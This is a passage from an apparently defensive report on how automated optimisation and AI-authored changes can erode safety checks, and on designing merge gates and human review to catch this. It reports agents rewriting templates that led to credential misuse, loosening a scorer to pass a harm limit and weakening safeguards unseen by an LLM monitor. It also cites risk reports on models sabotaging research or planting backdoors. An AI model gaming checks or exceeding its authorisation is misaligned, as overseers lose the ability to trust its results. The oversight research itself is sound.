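The researchers also tested GEPA, an existing program that uses a language model to study an agent's results and improve its prompt. GEPA made its own edits, so this test didn't rely on planted deletions. It scored only task success, keeping an edit if the agent did better on four tasks and then returning the version that scored best on 27 others.

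All three runs left the wording of the rules about login details unchanged. But two rewrote the template for the agent's notes, which then included an instruction to log in with the stored details. With DeepSeek's model, the rules still prevented misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses with rewritten templates led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting harness.

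A contract that protected only the rules would have allowed both changes. The researchers also used a language model to look for weakened safeguards, but it missed both changes and reported every safeguard intact. It flagged 17 rewrites of the rules, but when the researchers read them, they found that only two relaxed a check. Three runs and seven cases of misuse are too few to estimate how often this happens.

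### Freezing safeguards or testing without them

*Masked Erosion* compares two main ways to preserve overlapping safeguards. The first is to freeze their text, as a contract does with a protected file. The second is to test the proposed harness with each safeguard removed in turn, and accept the change only if the harness stays protected every time. The table compares this removal test with other gates in AppWorld, with six loops per gate.

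| Gate | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with 120 harm tests of each new version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with the removal test | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

Testing the new version for harm kept it safe with the current model but left most harnesses one deletion away from being exposed. The removal test preserved more safeguards with a similar amount of testing. The paired gate did best here because the deletions brought no real gain, but it was unreliable in OpsSim.

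When the agent had three steps per task in OpsSim, both remedies kept all six loops protected. Freezing only CONFIRM lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 5 percentage points compared with the greedy gate. The removal test lowered it by 35 points, because it kept three safeguards that used up the agent's steps. To freeze only CONFIRM, however, the researchers had to know in advance that it was the safeguard that mattered.

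Freezing the safety text kept every safeguard in four AppWorld loops where a language model rewrote the harness freely. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in that set, and led to misuse in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. But one of them gained a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks, because freezing can't prevent new text from working against the old.

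The removal test has its own limitations. It uses 30 harmful tasks for each safeguard, so a harness with ten safeguards would need 300 runs per proposal. With only 30 tasks per safeguard, a version that causes harm 10% of the time still passes about 18% of the time. The test also checks for the loss of whole safeguards, not changes to their wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, the agent weakened VERIFY and still passed the test.

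In the example project, the team could move the data filters and the code that applies them to a protected file, and use an acceptance gate for the rest of `train.py`. A removal test would require a separate training run for each filter removed, so it makes more sense before a release than on every change. The team should also repeat its harm tests whenever it changes the underlying model, even if no file in the harness has changed.

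## What is left to human reviewers

Several of the checks described so far send some changes to a person for review. The example check does this when someone adds test prompts, and only a person may correct the scorer or loosen the contract. Human review works only if the reviewer looks closely, understands the change and can stop it.

### Mechanical and attentional gates

Jarmak distinguishes two kinds of gate. A *mechanical gate* blocks an action until a condition holds, such as a valid signature or an unchanged hash. An *attentional gate* shows evidence to a person and requires a decision, so it depends on that person noticing a problem. In the example project, the check that blocks a higher harm limit is mechanical, and the step that sends 50 new test prompts to a reviewer is attentional.

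A mechanical gate can enforce its condition perfectly and still not protect what people think it protects, as when `train.py` shortened the answers before an unchanged `score.py` counted them. A gate can also *fail open*, letting changes through when part of it stops working. Jarmak found this in one of her own systems, where a hook required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing the code. The hook stopped enforcing this rule when a program it needed was missing.

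A gate that relies on a reviewer's attention fails when the reviewer clicks "approve" without studying the change, and the log looks the same as it would after a careful review. The gate also fails if the reviewer's decision has no effect. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain actions for human approval, and an audit later found scripts that could bypass it.

To test such a gate, Jarmak uses four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. For a reviewer in the example project, they would mean the following:

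- **Causal power:** a refusal blocks the merge by every route.
- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer can see the prompts, the scoring code and the results before deciding.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer has enough time, and the change doesn't pass by default when the time runs out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer knows that the job is to look for weakened rules, and means to do it.

The framework hasn't had an empirical test, so a gate that meets all four conditions could still miss weakenings.

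### What people can oversee

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts with research on how people work with algorithms. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green found little evidence that any of these requirements works. An agency can satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the algorithm, and in most of the research they chose the wrong cases. In London, for example, police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful input often call for explanations of the algorithm's output, but in several experiments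 explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that these policies do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the people operating it. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Jarmak thinks this finding applies only partly to code review. A reviewer can inspect the exact diff, run tests, look up the history and delay the merge, whereas a judge can't try out a decision to release a defendant. But those advantages help little if the reviewer has no time to use them.

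### Review load at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

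The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how the share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed.

| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
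| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that most of the extra pull requests got less attention, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, but this is weak evidence that the lost reviews had added little, because He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects and incidents. It is especially unsuitable for detecting weakened evaluations, since a test that accepts more produces fewer visible failures and nobody has a reason to revert it. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the researchers consider its productivity gain an upper bound.

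A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests the pressure isn't unique to this company. Most respondents who review AI-authored pull requests reported a higher volume and low-effort submissions from newcomers.

### Approval as a habit

People who are often asked for approval can start giving it automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic needed some that should be denied.

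The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, so habit might not explain the whole decline. They also knew they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. And Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated classifier. Even so, the result shows that a routine approval can offer little protection.

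Users were more critical of bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users don't approve everything. Reviewing a merge is closer to approving a plan than approving a command, since it happens less often and covers a complete piece of work. The 13.6% figure is therefore a warning for merge reviewers rather than an estimate of how many weakenings they would catch.

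### Should the gate replace review?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The paper's interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads help explain the appeal of such a rule, because the load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

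The case for replacing human review is based on the premises that people can't read everything, which the figures from He and colleagues support, and that automated checks catch more than people do. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having a tired person check the rest would have helped very little.

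However, this evidence concerns commands, and the classifier doesn't judge every edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can write to files in the project folder without a classifier call, because people can review those edits through version control. An edit to `limits.yaml` could therefore reach the merge unseen by either the user or the classifier. In an earlier test, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

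Replacing review also assumes that the team can write down in advance which changes are acceptable. It can do this for the harm limit, so the gate can refuse a change that raises the limit from 2% to 3% without anyone reading it. But a correction to the scorer can't be settled in advance, because someone has to decide whether twelve answers are really harmless. A language model could make that decision, but someone would then have to check how good its judgement is.

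### Should the gate direct review?

Another view is that the gate should handle the clear cases so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on monitoring agents for covert misbehavior. Sending only flagged cases to people improved the detection rate by about 15% compared with general oversight, at the same 1% false positive rate. The experiment didn't involve code review, but it supports the premise that people can catch more misbehavior when they review fewer, selected cases.

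The argument also depends on the gate selecting the right changes for review. A list of protected files is only a rough guide, as the shortened answers showed, and a reviewer who trusts the selection won't look elsewhere. Reviewers who see only unusual cases may also forget what normal ones look like, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms in 1983. A team can respond to both objections by giving reviewers a small random sample of the changes that passed automatically. The sample keeps reviewers familiar with ordinary work and lets the team estimate what the gate misses.

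### Does the gate make reviewers careless?

Critics fear that a passing check makes people less careful. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a speaker from OpenAI reports that this is starting to happen with the company's automated code reviewer, because people may take its approval to mean that the code is safe to deploy. Green cites research showing that *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

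The gate still blocks a change that raises a harm limit, however careless the reviewer has become, so this carelessness doesn't mean a team would be safer without the gate. The risk is in other changes, if reviewers read "no protected rule changed" as "this change is safe". The gate's message can help prevent that misreading by listing what the gate didn't check, such as the behaviour of `train.py`.

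In the data from He and colleagues, human comments became rarer as automated review spread, but the load per reviewer doubled over the same period, and either could be the cause. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others of similar size to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. None of these studies isolated the effect of a gate. To do that, researchers would have to show reviewers the same planted rule-weakening changes with and without a passing check.

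Of the three positions, directing review has the best support, provided that the gate sends people few enough changes to read properly.

### A day with 400 changes

Suppose the example project grows until agents and developers submit 400 changes a day. Of these, 5% touch a protected file, and one in 20 of those actually weakens a rule. A person reviews every change that touches a protected file, either because the check refers it or because the author asks for an exception.

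The reviewer then gets 20 changes a day, of which one weakens a rule and 19 are harmless. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes five hours. Reading all 400 would take 100 hours, a full day's work for more than twelve people.

Now suppose the team protects several more files that people often edit for good reasons, and false blocks double from 19 to 38. The reviewer then has 39 changes to read, only one of which weakens a rule, and reading them all takes nearly ten hours. If the reviewer still has only five hours, they can spend less than eight minutes on each change.

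The effect on safety depends on how many weakenings the reviewer catches. There are about 250 a year, one for each working day. A reviewer who catches 90% lets 25 through. If the heavier load lowers that rate to 80%, 50 get through. A reviewer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would let through about 216.

The other 380 changes a day touch only free files, so the gate passes them without review. If one of the 380 is a weakening, half of all weakenings avoid review, even though the rate is 19 times lower than among changes to protected files. If one in 100 is a weakening, there are 3.8 a day outside the protected files and one inside them, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only 21% of the total.

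Reviewing a random sample helps to measure this gap but hardly closes it. Reading ten of the 380 changes takes another two and a half hours a day. If one change in 100 is a weakening, reviewers would find about one every ten working days, while 37 others went through. Those they found would be enough to show the team within a few months that its contract leaves out something important.

The team can measure how often a reviewer misses a weakened rule by occasionally planting one among the changes the gate sends for review. The gate must block planted changes from merging even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer catches 30 out of 30, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate for similar changes is below about 10%. The planted changes have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer could easily spot a limit that jumps from 2% to 50%.

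### What a reviewer needs to judge a loosening

A diff shows which lines changed, but the reviewer has to decide whether the project should accept more than it did before. For the earlier correction to the scorer, which had counted twelve refusals as harmful, a useful request might look like this:

```
rule:            scoring-code
before:          any answer that names the poison is harmful
after:           an answer that names the poison but refuses to help is harmless
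newly accepted:  12 answers, attached in full
asked by:        agent, during the task "bring the harm rate under 2%"
old rule:        current model fails, 31 of 1,000
new rule:        current model passes, 19 of 1,000
known bad:       3 faulty models, all still refused
```

The lines marked `before` and `after` state the rule in words, because a few changed characters in the scoring code can be hard to interpret. A program should produce the counts and attach the answers, since the agent might leave unfavorable ones out of its own summary.

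The newly accepted cases are the most important part of the request. Here, the reviewer can read all twelve answers in a few minutes. If the change instead raised the harm limit from 2% to 3%, the request would show that models with 21 to 30 harmful answers in 1,000 would now pass. The reviewer could then consider whether the team would be willing to release such a model.

Running the old rule on the current model shows whether the loosening decides the result. In this request it does, because the model fails under the old rule and passes under the new one. The reviewer therefore has a reason to look harder at the correction, though it may still be right. The three faulty models test whether the new scorer still catches what it should.

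The reviewer also needs to know who or what asked for the change. The developer asked for a lower harm rate, and the agent inferred that the scorer should change. Anthropic's classifier often failed on this kind of distinction. In most of the misses the company examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite its history.

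A label that says only "AI-generated" is less informative. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024), which Jarmak describes, 28 developers checked code more thoroughly and repaired it better when they knew a machine had written it. But the label would probably lose much of its effect at a company where 90% of changes carry it.

A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. Jarmak recommends questions that require evidence, such as which boundary changed and which forbidden case shows that it still holds. For the scorer, the gate could have the reviewer classify the twelve answers before it shows the agent's labels. In a 199-person experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), steps like this reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, but explanations did not. Participants most disliked the steps that worked best, so a team should reserve them for changes that loosen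 a rule.

### Who may approve

Whoever proposes loosening a rule shouldn't approve the change. When an agent proposes it, the developer who assigned the task also has a stake in the decision, because they want the task finished. A second developer who doesn't depend on the result is a better choice. A second agent would formally separate the roles, but if it runs on the same model, it may accept the same bad argument.

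The approver has to understand the evaluation as well as be independent. The OpenAI speaker says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a review comment was correct when they didn't maintain the code. In a small team, the only person who understands the scorer may be the one who asked for the change. One solution is to require two approvals, with an outsider checking the evidence and a maintainer checking the code.

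The approver also needs the authority to refuse. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go only to people who can stop or change the action. A target such as merged pull requests per engineer makes refusing harder, since every refusal lowers a colleague's count.

### Exceptions and emergencies

Some loosenings are meant to be temporary. A team might accept a 3% harm limit for two weeks on an internal research model while it repairs the training data. If it simply edits `limits.yaml`, someone has to remember to change the number back. A separate exception leaves the normal limit in place:

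```
exception:
  rule:         harm-limit
  value:        3
  applies_to:   internal research model
  approved_by:  a named person
  expires:      14 days after approval
```

When the exception expires, the check automatically goes back to using 2%. The CI service should supply the date, since an agent could alter a date stored in the project. The team also has to record which models relied on the exception and test them again, because its expiry doesn't make those models safer.

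Expiry dates keep exceptions from accumulating. If a team grants one exception a week and each lasts two weeks, about two are open at any time. Without expiry dates, 52 would be open after a year. If the team keeps renewing the same exception, either the rule is too strict or the team is no longer following it.

Emergencies need a faster route. If a released model starts giving dangerous answers while the service that runs the contract check is down, a gate that blocks every merge would prolong the harm by keeping the team from restoring the previous version. Jarmak recommends allowing an emergency bypass that records who is responsible, the reason, what the bypass covers, the evidence available at the time, and the required follow-up. She warns that an unrecorded bypass makes the gate optional whenever people are under pressure.

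In the example project, the bypass could cover one commit and require credentials that no agent can reach. Once the service is working again, the check should run on that commit, and a second person should review the decision to bypass the gate. Restoring a version that has already passed the gate is usually safer than merging an unchecked repair. In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), which Jarmak cites, time pressure made errors from trusting the AI more severe, but not more frequent.

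### What AI developers disclose

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly, and describes a dedicated code review model that OpenAI trained in response. According to the paper, the model now covers all pull requests in OpenAI's internal repositories, but that doesn't show how many of the changes a person also reads.

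OpenAI has an option that lets a separate agent, instead of the user, approve actions that cross the boundary of an agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that the company uses it internally for long tasks. Anthropic's auto mode is likewise the default for all internal use of Claude Code, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

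Anthropic has also published risk reports on its own models. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes pull-request monitoring among the company's safeguards. A later report describes how a model might sabotage safety research, plant backdoors in code or poison future models' training data. For another, Anthropic gave Claude access to internal documents, Slack channels and the codebase and had it write a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As that headline indicates, developers' lapses sometimes become public. A lapse shows that a safeguard failed, but it shows little about how the company normally reviews changes.

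To judge that routine, an outsider would need to know what share of changes to training, evaluation and safety code a person reads before the merge, how often that person rejects the change, and how many deliberately planted weakenings reviewers catch. Anthropic's two articles on auto mode give none of these numbers and don't say whether such code gets stricter review than other code. The first number, at least, is not hard to collect. He and colleagues used one company's ordinary pull-request records to calculate the share of all changes that had a human review.
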